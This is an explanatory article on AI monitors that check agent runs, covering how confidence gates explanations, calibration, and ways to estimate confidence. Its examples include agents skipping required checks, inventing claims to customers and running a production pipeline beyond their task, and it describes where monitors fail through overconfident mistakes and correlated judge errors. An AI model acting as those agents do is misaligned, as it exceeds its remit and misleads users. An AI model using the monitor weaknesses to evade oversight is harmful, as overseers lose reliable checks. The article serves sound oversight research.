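# Gating an AI Monitor's Explanations on the Confidence of Its Verdict

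## What a monitor reports

An AI monitor is a model that reads and judges another AI system's output, reasoning or actions. Companies run monitors over AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools, because agents produce more work than people can read. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), monitoring can prevent harm by detecting mistakes and other concerning behaviour and triggering automated safeguards or human review. Many monitors are large language models (LLMs) with a prompt that specifies what to look for. Researchers who use such models to grade text call them LLM judges.

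A monitor's main output is a verdict, usually "faulty" or "clean". Many monitors also give an explanation of the verdict and a confidence, which is a number for how likely the verdict is to be correct. A gate is a rule that shows, withholds or changes the explanation according to a score, such as this confidence. The simplest gate shows the explanation when confidence is high and hides it otherwise. Whether this helps depends on how often explanations are wrong and whether the wrong ones occur mostly when confidence is low.

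### A refund without an eligibility check

An AI agent handles a customer's refund request at an online shop. The shop's written procedure requires the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item, confirm that the order is eligible, refund exactly the authorised amount and reply. The agent skips the eligibility check, but the order happens to qualify, so the customer receives the same refund and reply as in a correct run. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built this case by deleting one step from a correct run.

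No money went astray, but the operator still needs to know. The refund tool has no eligibility check of its own, so only the agent's adherence to the procedure stands between an ineligible order and a payment. A monitor that reads just the request and the reply cannot find the fault, because neither contains any trace of it. A monitor that reads every step can find it, and its report might look like this (the values are illustrative):

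| Output | Content for the refund run |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Faulty |
| Verdict confidence | 0.9 |
| Step citation | Step 4, the refund |
| Fault type | Skipped precondition |
| Quotation | The log line that records the refund call |
| Rationale | The agent issued the refund without first confirming that the order was eligible. |

The verdict is the primary output because it determines whether the system takes an action, such as sending an alert, blocking a step, or adding the case to a reviewer's queue. The secondary outputs are the explanation, which consists of the step citation, fault type, quotation and rationale, and the confidence, which is a number about the verdict. The model need not write the verdict first. In Mohammadi's format, it writes its reasoning first, followed by the verdict, step, type and confidence.

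Any part of the explanation can be wrong while the verdict is right. The monitor might correctly flag the run but cite the policy lookup instead of the refund, or cite the refund but give the wrong fault type. Which step is "the right step" is also sometimes a matter of convention. The fault in the refund case is a missing check, which has no line in the log. Mohammadi's labels place it at the refund, the action that the check should have preceded. A monitor that must support its verdict with a quotation has the same difficulty, because it can quote the refund call but not the missing check.

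Mohammadi's prompt defines confidence as "your probability that your own verdict is correct", on a scale from 0.5 for a coin flip to 1.0 for certainty. The score therefore applies only to the verdict, in the first row of the table, and not to the step, the type or the reasons. A reader who sees 0.9 at the foot of such a report may well mistake it for a grade of the whole report.

### Accurate, faithful, plausible, useful

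People who call an explanation "good" can mean at least four things. *Explanation accuracy* means that what the explanation says about the run is true and that it names the real fault. "The agent read the policy before paying" is true of the refund run but isn't an accurate explanation, because it identifies no fault. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines *faithfulness* as how accurately an explanation reflects the true reasoning process of the model, here the monitor, and separates it from *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find the explanation. *Usefulness* is whether someone who acts on the explanation gets a better result.

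An explanation can be accurate without being faithful. Suppose the monitor flags most full-price refunds regardless of the steps taken, and writes a rationale mentioning the missing check only after reaching its verdict. The rationale is true, but the monitor would have flagged the run even if the check had been done. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) draws the same distinction for models that answer questions about images, noting that an objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached its conclusion in a different way. Such a monitor is plausible, since one of Mohammadi's monitors, which saw only requests and replies, flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds.

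Conversely, an explanation can accurately describe how the monitor reached its verdict and still be false about the run. A monitor might misread the customer's email address, mistake the order for someone else's, and flag the run for that reason. If it then reports that reason, its explanation is faithful but false, even though the verdict is correct by luck.

An explanation can be plausible even when it is neither accurate nor faithful. "The agent refunded the full price although the item carried a restocking fee" reads like an ordinary audit finding, and a busy reviewer could accept it even though the item carried no fee and the monitor's verdict had nothing to do with fees. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a court reads a model's prediction about reoffending and mistakes the attached explanation for the model's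 actual reasoning. An accurate explanation can also fail to convince. A reviewer who sees that the agent read the policy and paid the right amount may be unpersuaded by "No eligibility call precedes step 4."

The other three properties are easiest to mistake for usefulness. Suppose the refund agent also ended its reply with an invented promise that a courier would collect the item tomorrow. The monitor accurately and faithfully cites the missing check. An engineer restores the check and reruns the case, but the run is still faulty because the agent still invents the promise. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) documents this pattern in explanations of refused requests. For example, a family applies for public housing with assets above the limit and a home of its own, either of which bars admission. The LLM's explanation cites only the assets, so the family brings them under the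 limit, reapplies and is refused again. Across 20 models, when a refusal had several reasons, knowing that an explanation cited a true reason gave almost no information about whether acting on it could work. The LLMs explained decisions that a rule system had made, so the finding is about accuracy and usefulness and doesn't show how well a monitor explains its own verdicts.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe the opposite case, a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers that come with highlighted content words and make better decisions, although the highlights never describe what the system did. A monitor that gave polished rationales for correct verdicts and garbled ones for incorrect verdicts would be useful in the same way. Better decisions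 by reviewers therefore don't prove that the explanations are true.

The four properties also differ in how hard they are to check. Checking plausibility requires only readers, while checking accuracy requires a run with a known fault, and checking usefulness requires someone to act on the explanation and see what happens. Faithfulness is the hardest to check because nobody observes a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that different proxies make different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Human judgement is not a suitable proxy. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it measures plausibility, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that a check must be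 able to refute the explanation.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, built a check of that kind for LLM judges that compare two summaries. They keep the summaries fixed and swap the labels that tell the judge whether a language model or an older method wrote each one. They then measure how much the explanation changes in cases where the ranking stays the same. An equivalent test for the refund run would attach an irrelevant badge to the log and check whether the rationale changes when the verdict does not. A changed rationale is a bad sign, because the evidence is still the same. An unchanged one is weaker evidence of faithfulness, since a monitor that printed the same stock sentence every time would pass. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which seems unavoidable with tests like these.

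A reviewer working on the refund case most needs the rationale to be accurate, which means it must locate the fault correctly. Faithfulness matters more to someone who reads the rationale to decide whether to trust the monitor on the next case.

### False alarms, calibration and ranking

A false alarm is a "faulty" verdict on a clean run, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean runs that the monitor flags. When faults are rare, even a low rate can make many of the flags wrong. Mohammadi's step-reading monitor raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but with so few runs the 95% interval for its rate extends to 3.6%. If 5% of live runs were faulty and the monitor's true rate were 3.6%, only 55% of its flags would be right. For the monitor that saw only requests and replies, which had a measured rate of 33%, only 9% would be right. Every false alarm also comes with a bad explanation,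 because a clean run has no fault to cite.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. A monitor with confidence c(x) on run x is calibrated if, for every value p,

$$P(\text{verdict correct} \mid c(x) = p) = p.$$

A calibrated monitor can still make a confident mistake. In one of Mohammadi's runs, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription, which no step of the run mentions, and the monitor called the run clean at confidence 0.92. A calibrated monitor is wrong in eight of every hundred verdicts at that confidence. It would be miscalibrated only if its error rate there were higher or lower than 8%.

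AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Chance gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank negative cases higher. Arunkumar found that the signal "cites a true reason" had an AUROC of 0.49 on refusals with several reasons. On refusals with a single reason, where a person only has to fix the cited reason, the same signal reached 0.93 for the small open models.

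A monitor's confidence can be well calibrated but poor at ranking its verdicts, or the reverse. A monitor that is right 80% of the time and always states 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones. If a monitor instead states 0.99 whenever it is right and 0.98 whenever it is wrong, every correct verdict ranks above every incorrect one, but its stated confidence is far too high if it is often wrong.

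### Answering only above a threshold

Selective prediction lets a model answer when its confidence passes a threshold and abstain otherwise. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, set out the rule for image classifiers, and Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, apply it to LLM judges. With f(x) for the verdict and λ for the threshold:

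$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } c(x) \ge \lambda \\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Coverage is the share of cases in which the monitor answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 runs and answers only when its confidence is at least 0.8. If it answers on 700 runs and 35 of those verdicts are wrong, its coverage is 0.70 and its selective risk is 0.05. A higher threshold lowers coverage and, if more confident verdicts are more likely to be correct, also lowers risk. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) plots risk against coverage as the threshold rises from 0 to 1.

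Geifman and El-Yaniv observe that, for this purpose, confidence has to rank cases coherently but need not be a true probability. Calibration matters when someone reads the number itself or sets the threshold λ at 0.9 expecting 90% accuracy. Jung and colleagues avoid relying on that expectation by using a small set of human-labelled cases to choose the threshold.

### The assumption behind a confidence gate

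A gate on explanations borrows the same rule and changes what it controls. It shows the explanation e(x) if c(x) ≥ t and hides it otherwise, for some threshold t. In ordinary selective prediction, the confidence score and the output it controls belong together: the number is about the verdict, and the rule releases or withholds the verdict. Here the number is about the verdict and the rule releases or withholds something else. The gate improves the accuracy of what reviewers see only if

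$$P(e \text{ accurate} \mid c \ge t) > P(e \text{ accurate} \mid c < t),$$

that is, only if explanations go wrong where verdicts are uncertain.

There are decent reasons to expect this. A long or confusing log makes both the verdict and the step harder to get right, and if false alarms are concentrated at low confidence, so are their explanations. But *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) warns that nothing guarantees it. A model that has learned a shortcut can be accurate and confident while relying on the wrong features. The monitor that flags nearly all full-price refunds could be such a model, stating high confidence and giving reasons unconnected to its verdict. It is just as easy to construct the opposite failure. A monitor may locate the missing check exactly but state a confidence of 0.55 because its prompt leaves unclear whether a skipped check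 counts as a fault when the refund was correct. The gate would then hide an explanation that would let a reviewer settle the case in seconds.

We can test this assumption directly by labeling explanations from runs with known faults as accurate or inaccurate, then computing the AUROC of verdict confidence with the accurate explanations as positives. An AUROC near 0.5 means the gate is about as likely to hide an accurate explanation as an inaccurate one, and an AUROC below 0.5 means it tends to hide the accurate ones. The test should cover all "faulty" verdicts and then only the correct ones, because false alarms can create an association between confidence and accuracy even if confidence doesn't predict which correct verdicts have accurate explanations. Stradiotti and colleagues ran a test of this form on a model that predicts whether a football shot will score. People rated the model's explanations,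 and prediction confidence ranked the good ones above the bad with an AUROC of 0.46, about chance. This result is a reason to run the test on monitors, but it may not apply to them, because the explanations were importance scores for features such as distance to goal and the ratings were opinions.

The answer matters in practice because people and programs act on the secondary outputs. A reviewer with a long log reads the cited step first. If the citation is wrong, the reviewer may find nothing wrong with that step and dismiss a correct alert. A ticketing system uses the fault type to decide which team receives the case. Mohammadi treats detecting a fault and naming it as different problems, and advises anyone who routes tickets by verdict to evaluate the naming separately. An engineer repairs what the rationale describes. Developers also use step-level feedback as a training signal, where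 a wrong citation penalises a sound step and fails to correct the one that issued the refund without its check.

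## Measuring how confident a monitor is in its verdict

Gating requires a confidence c(x) for every verdict, and operators have five main ways to get one. They can read the probability the model assigns to the verdict word, ask the model how sure it is, run it several times and count how often it gives each verdict, compare its verdict with those of other models, or train a small classifier on its activations (the intermediate values the network computes).

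| Source of confidence | Access needed | Extra cost per verdict | Labelled cases needed to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-token probability | Token scores | None | None |
| Stated confidence | Text | A few words of output | None |
| Vote share | Text | One full run per extra sample | None |
| Agreement between models | Text from several models | One full run per extra model | None |
| Activation classifier | Internal activations | Almost none | Many |

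Every method needs labelled cases, where the right verdict is already known, to check its confidence scores. Only the classifier also needs them to produce its scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that labels from one task and unlabelled cases from a second can't guarantee calibration on the second without an assumption about how the tasks are related.

### Expected calibration error

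In a finite sample few verdicts share exactly the same confidence, so researchers measure calibration by sorting verdicts into bins. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by how many of the n verdicts fall in each bin B:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a monitor gives 100 verdicts and uses only three confidence values:

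| Confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The monitor's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.08. We can reduce the ECE on these verdicts to zero by relabelling confidences of 0.95 as 0.85, 0.75 as 0.70 and 0.55 as 0.50.

The relabelling doesn't change the ranking, though. Pairing each of the 77 correct verdicts with each of the 23 wrong ones gives 1,771 pairs. The correct verdict has the higher confidence in 819 pairs, and the two tie in 673. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.65, both before and after the relabelling. Nine of the 23 errors are still in the top group, where a gate would let them through. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that any strictly increasing rescaling of a score leaves its AUROC unchanged.

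ECE also depends on where the bin edges fall, so many studies report the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one), and lower is better. In the example, it falls only from 0.172 to 0.165, because it also penalises a monitor for failing to separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

### The probability of the verdict token

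A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt asks for F (faulty) or C (clean), software can take the logits of those two letters at the first position and convert them into a probability:

$$P(\text{faulty}) = \frac{e^{z_F}}{e^{z_F} + e^{z_C}}$$

Measuring confidence from the monitor's logits takes one pass through the network, without generating any text. However, commercial interfaces to frontier models generally don't expose logits.

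The formula returns a number even if the model was about to write something other than one of the two letters. A model that would have opened with "Let's compare" might give the two letters a combined 1% of the probability, which the formula scales up to 100%. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, measured the consequences. They showed five small open models from the Qwen3, Llama and Phi families pairs of responses, each pair in both orders, and told them to name the better response in exactly one character. They took each verdict once from the first-token logits and once from the text the model wrote when allowed to continue.

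On JudgeBench, a set of hard technical comparisons, the three Qwen3 judges would not have opened with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, compared with under 3% for the Llama and Phi judges. The rate was hard to predict. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, changing the two allowed answers from X and Y to 1 and 2 lowered it from 49% to 32%, and switching to a benchmark of short instruction-following items lowered it to 0%.

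In the pooled Qwen3 results, there were 924 pairs on which the judge didn't open with a verdict. Swapping the order of the responses changed which one was preferred on 829 of these pairs (89.7%) under the forced reading, compared with 439 (47.5%) for the written verdicts. In 827 of those 829 cases, the forced reading favored whichever response came first.

A team that checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of ten test conditions, because the judges were close to guessing on those pairs under either method.

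Even when a judge opens with a verdict, its written conclusion can contradict that opening letter. In samples of 300 such pairs per judge, this happened in 5.5% of readable answers for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 5.4% for Phi, 2.8% for the larger Qwen3 model and none for Llama. Villuri and colleagues suggest using the first token when it is a verdict and having the judge write an answer only when it isn't. This cut the number of written answers by 85.5%.

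The study covers verdicts on pairs from models of at most 8 billion parameters. A monitor that labels a single run has no "first response" to default to, but its confidence would come from the same kind of logits. When it hasn't settled on a verdict, that confidence may therefore reflect a habit, such as a preference for one letter. An easy check, which needs no labels, is to count how often the most likely first token is a verdict.

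When a monitor writes its reasoning before its verdict, the probability of the verdict token largely measures whether the verdict fits that reasoning. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, tested token probabilities on seven judges that reason before answering. On JudgeBench, the AUROC for telling correct verdicts from wrong ones ranged from 0.44 to 0.64, and five of the seven judges were within about 0.07 of chance (0.5).

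### Confidence stated in words or numbers

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number is popular because it works with any model that returns text. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant and Huang, 2026) asked 15 frontier models for their confidence and found Brier scores from 0.103 for the best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Several models with reasonable accuracy still scored worse than 0.1875, the score someone would get by guessing right a quarter of the time and always stating 25% confidence.

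The usual error is overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average stated confidence of 88% against 79% accuracy. The gap widened on harder questions because confidence fell more slowly than accuracy. If monitors behave the same way, their stated confidence is most inflated on long, confusing runs, where a reviewer most needs it.

Judges also show this pattern. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models to pick the better of two responses and give a probability for each option. They compared these models with JEV, a commercial judge that returns only probabilities. The table shows how many of each judge's errors had a confidence of 0.9 or more, on ordinary comparisons (RewardBench) and on JudgeBench.

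| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 68% |
| JEV | 21% | 12% |

A threshold of 0.9 would let through more than half of Gemini's mistakes. High confidence is still informative, since GPT-6 Astra was wrong on only 3.5% and 2.0% of the verdicts it gave at that confidence. A strong judge makes few errors, but it makes many of them with high confidence. Confidence failed altogether on 200 open-ended answers that came with no reference text. JEV and two GPT models were right on 54% to 56% of these, with average confidences of 0.91 to 0.96, and JEV's confidence separated its errors from its correct verdicts no better than chance (AUROC 0.498).

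Confidence can also mislead when a question has no right answer. In a pilot for *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna answered legal questions and could decline to choose an option. On the questions with no correct option, it still chose one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91 in those wrong choices. A monitor is in much the same position when it has to name the faulty step in a run that has none.

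Operators can rescale stated confidence using labelled cases, but a correction fitted on one task may not work on another. Afrin and Shihab tested this on eight small open judges whose raw scores had an expected calibration error of 0.393. A standard two-parameter correction fitted on one task and applied to another worsened the Brier score in 34% of transfers. A one-parameter correction fitted on just 16 labelled cases from the new task worsened it in only 9%. One judge also gave no readable number on up to 21% of cases, so a gate needs a rule for handling such cases.

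Stated confidence can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave models 200 factual questions along with a document that contained a wrong answer. In one condition, the model first answered from memory and then saw the document. In another, the prompt told it to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. In a third, the prompt told it to answer only from the document. Each time, the model wrote its reasoning, rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and then answered.

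If the confidence ratings reflect knowledge, models should accept the false document more often when their confidence is low. Six of the eight model versions did, with weak correlations between −0.16 and −0.23. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without extended thinking, the correlation was about zero, although its ratings varied the most. When told to rely on its own knowledge, Claude often accepted the document's answer anyway and reported high confidence. Jeripity Venkata concludes that Claude's confidence tracked how the instructions were framed rather than what it knew.

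That conclusion may be a little too strong. The pooled figure includes the document-only condition, where a high rating means confidence in the document. On obscure facts in the other two conditions, the correlation was −0.59 for Claude, not far from the −0.73 for GPT-4o, so Claude's ratings did carry information in this narrower comparison. However, real knowledge of the fact correlated only weakly with confidence (0.13 across models on obscure facts). Although the experiment tested recall of facts, it gives operators a reason not to reuse one monitor prompt's threshold for another. Prompts such as "flag anything suspicious" and "flag only clear violations" could produce different confidences on the same run.

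### Vote share over repeated samples

A third method runs the same monitor k times with some randomness and uses the share of runs that gave the most common verdict as the measure of confidence. It needs only the monitor's text output. The cost grows with k. Li and colleagues estimate about $12 per 1,000 judgments for GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, so ten runs per judgment would cost roughly $120. A smaller k costs less but makes the measure coarser. With three runs and two possible verdicts, the share can only be 2/3 or 1.

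Vote share measures how stable the verdict is, and a stable verdict can be wrong. A monitor that misreads the customer's email address the same way every time will flag the refund run in all ten samples. Radharapu and colleagues found that ten-sample voting tended to make Llama judges overconfident and Qwen judges underconfident, so no single correction would suit both. The samples also show whether the explanation stays the same, which could be a separate confidence signal.

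### Severity scores from coding-agent monitors

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compares resampling one model with combining several on actual monitoring work. The study used 2,904 trajectories, each a complete record of an agent's session. An LLM inserted failures into real coding sessions: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, unwanted deletions, ignored instructions and other security problems. Sixteen models then scored each trajectory from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic).

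A severity score measures how bad a problem is, not how likely the verdict is to be correct. A monitor can assign high confidence to a verdict that a problem is trivial. Teams apply thresholds to both severity and confidence, and in both cases they have trouble when two models use the scale differently. In this study, "calibration" means closeness to a reference severity.

The models used the severity scale differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to score high and the Claude models low. In one case, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, changing data in ways that were hard to reverse. The reference severity was 8, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it a 2, Opus 4.8 a 5 and GPT-5.5 a 7. In another case, an agent committed a website token that is public by design. The reference severity was 2, but Opus 4.8 gave it a 3 and GPT-5.5 a 7. An alert threshold of 7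 would therefore flag both cases with GPT-5.5 and neither with Opus 4.8, so each model needs its own threshold.

Letting the judges think before answering raised the small judges' rank correlation with the reference by 0.06 to 0.09 but barely changed the frontier judges' correlation. Apollo suggests that writing the required rationale, which is detailed and structured, may already provide most of the benefit of thinking first. The rationale's length had almost no relation to score quality.

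Averaging scores from different models worked better than averaging scores from repeated runs of one model. A model's score on a run combines the true severity, a bias that the model repeats each time, and random noise. Averaging many runs of one model reduces the noise but leaves the bias. Averaging several models also averages their biases, which partly cancel when one model scores too high and another too low. Frontier models' scores had little noise, so repeated runs helped them little.

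Combining judges modestly improved agreement with the reference severities. The best single judge, Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference, and adding GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. The trio costs $0.89 per trajectory, compared with $0.42 for Opus alone. Apollo picked the best combinations on the same data it scored them on, which inflates their scores. The reference severities also came from a pipeline of several LLMs, which might partly explain why an average of several LLMs matches them. Apollo's staff agreed with the pipeline in 99 of the 100 cases they reviewed by hand.

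### Agreement between different models

An operator can also measure confidence by counting how many models reach the same verdict, instead of averaging their scores. But models share errors, so a unanimous panel is wrong more often than it would be if their errors were independent. Apollo found that the scoring errors of models from the same company were often strongly correlated, with correlations of up to 0.78 among the Claude models.

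A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ between the errors of n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. Unanimity was still informative, since the panel's accuracy over all items was only 72%, but it did not make a verdict virtually certain.

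Better models from different companies still make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were 91% to 93% accurate on RewardBench. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Mixing frontier models with small open ones made the judges more independent but the majority vote slightly less accurate.

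A second judge's agreement may be least useful when the first judge is confident. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, collected 84 of JEV's most confident errors on graded criteria and compared them with three LLM judges' verdicts on the same items. The LLMs gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if the errors were independent. Some of these errors are debatable, since human raters disagreed on most of the items that had several raters. Even so, a second model's agreement added little protection against them.

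### A classifier trained on activations

Operators who run an open model can estimate its confidence from its activations instead of its words. Radharapu and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of each judgment, usually from a middle layer, and trained a *linear probe*, a linear model that predicts from them whether the verdict is correct, using the Brier score as the loss. The probe adds almost no computation when the judge runs, and it needed about a tenth of the computation of ten-sample voting. But its training set came from a pool of roughly 23,000 labelled comparisons, and a probe may need retraining whenever its judge changes.

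The probes had lower ECE than stated confidence on JudgeBench, which they had not seen in training. Their ranking improved much less:

| Judge on JudgeBench | ECE, stated | ECE, ten votes | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.188 | 0.171 | 0.119 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

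For Llama 70B, the probe roughly halved the calibration error but left the ranking of cases unchanged, so a gate that shows the most confident half of cases would let through about as many errors as before. On the easier RewardBench, the probes were underconfident, and stated confidence had the lower ECE for all six of the main judges. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the judges' high accuracy there, which made their habitual overconfidence look like good calibration.

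A classifier can also work without activations. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, predict when each of ten judges will agree with human experts from features of the text alone, such as its length, readability and topic. This approach suits closed models, though training the classifier still requires human scores.

An operator who has recorded whether each cited step was right could train either kind of classifier on those labels instead of on whether the verdict was correct. The output would then estimate how accurate the explanation is.

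## Two models of how explanation accuracy falls with confidence

An operator with no labels for cited steps can still work out how citation accuracy should fall with verdict confidence by making some assumptions about how the monitor works. The two models below illustrate this using chosen inputs, not measurements of any monitor. Both concern step citations on runs that the monitor flags as faulty and treat its confidence as calibrated.

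### Know or guess

Suppose the monitor either knows that a run is faulty or guesses. When it knows, the verdict is always right. When it guesses, the verdict is right with probability g. If the monitor knows in a share k of the flags it gives at confidence p, then

$$p = k + (1-k)\,g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{p-g}{1-g}.$$

A knowing monitor cites the right step with probability r, which can be below 1 because a monitor that has seen the fault may still name a neighbouring step. A guessing monitor picks one of the n steps at random, and its pick can be right only if the run really is faulty. Hence

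$$P(\text{cited step right}) = k\,r + (1-k)\,\frac{g}{n}.$$

With g = 0.5, n = 10 and r = 0.95:

| Confidence p | Share known, k | Right step, all flags | Right step, correct flags only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 86% | 91% |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 59% | 74% |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 23% | 38% |

Citation accuracy falls by 1.8 points for each point of lost confidence, because k falls twice as fast as p and nearly all the right citations come from cases where the monitor knows the answer. For 80% of the cited steps to be right, confidence must be about 0.92. Accuracy still falls steeply in the last column, which leaves out false alarms, so in this model a gate hides wrong explanations of true alarms as well as the explanations of false alarms.

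The result depends heavily on g. If a guess ignores the run, g is roughly the share of faulty runs in the traffic. With g = 0.05, the three accuracies become 90%, 75% and 55%. When faults are rare, a guessed flag is almost always a false alarm, so a monitor can reach a confidence of 0.6 only if most of its flags are not guesses. On live traffic with few faults, a given confidence is therefore stronger evidence that the citation is correct than it is on a test set where half the runs are faulty.

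Psychologists call an observer of this kind a high-threshold observer. Howe and Webb (2014), in *Detecting Unidentified Changes*, used one to calculate how often people who report a change in a picture would fail to say what changed. The model is weak in that it allows no degrees of suspicion between knowing and guessing.

### Highest score wins

Suppose instead that the monitor gives every step a suspicion score. The scores of sound steps follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a fault raises the mean for its step by d. The monitor flags the run if the highest score, m, passes a threshold, and it cites the step with that score.

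Some real systems come close to this. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and *SCAN* (2025) takes the lowest step score as the score of the whole response, which is the same rule with the sign reversed.

On a faulty run, a highest score of m can arise in two ways. The faulty step may have scored m while the n − 1 sound steps scored less. Or one of the sound steps scored m while the faulty step and the other sound steps scored less. With φ for the height of the normal curve and Φ for the area to its left, the two densities are

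$$\varphi(m-d)\,\Phi(m)^{n-1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad (n-1)\,\varphi(m)\,\Phi(m)^{n-2}\,\Phi(m-d).$$

Dividing one by the other gives the odds that the cited step is right:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{e^{\,dm-d^2/2}\;\Phi(m)}{(n-1)\,\Phi(m-d)}.$$

These odds always rise with m. The slope of the log odds is d − [λ(m − d) − λ(m)], where λ(x) = φ(x)/Φ(x). As x increases, λ(x) falls, but by less than the increase in x. The difference in brackets is therefore less than d, so the slope is positive.

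To connect m with verdict confidence, compare how often faulty and clean runs produce a highest score of m. The ratio is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[e^{\,dm-d^2/2} + (n-1)\,\frac{\Phi(m-d)}{\Phi(m)}\right],$$

and multiplying it by the prior odds of a fault gives the odds that the run is faulty. With d = 2, n = 10 and half of all runs faulty:

| Highest score m | Verdict confidence | Right step, given a faulty run | Right step, all runs with this score |
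|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 37% | 8% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 62% | 34% |
| 3 | 0.86 | 88% | 76% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 98% | 96% |

The second column depends on how common faults are, but the third doesn't. If only 5% of runs were faulty, a highest score of 4 would mean a confidence of 0.68 instead of 0.98, but the citation would still be right in 98% of the true faults flagged at that confidence. On a test set where half the runs are faulty, a confidence of 0.68 corresponds to a score of about 2.4, and the citation is right in only 73% of the true faults. Both models therefore predict that a confidence threshold chosen on such a test set will hide too many good citations on live traffic, where faults are rarer.

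The two models give similar results at high confidence. If a monitor that knows of a fault always cites the right step (r = 1), the know-or-guess model gives 74% right citations at a confidence of 0.86, against 76% for the highest-score model in the table. At a confidence of 0.55, the know-or-guess model gives 14% and the highest-score model 34%, because in the latter even a weak suspicion tends to fall on the right step. A low-confidence citation is therefore a useful hint if monitors score each step, but close to a random pick if they either know or guess.

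The cited step need not be the one with the highest score. *ProcessBench* tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or recognize that the solution is correct. For this task, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) cites the first step whose estimated validity falls below 0.5. Under such a rule, a sound step that crosses the threshold by chance is cited even if a later step is much more suspicious, so a high maximum score is no longer good evidence that the citation is correct. With the scores above, a threshold of 2 and the fault at step 10, at least one of the nine sound steps crosses first in 19% of runs.

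### What radiology adds

Radiologists face the same two tasks, since they must say whether a scan shows a lesion and where it is. The ROC curve, the usual summary of performance on the yes-or-no task, plots the share of diseased scans a reader flags against the false-alarm rate as the threshold for flagging changes. A localisation-ROC curve counts a diseased scan as flagged only if the reader also locates the lesion correctly.

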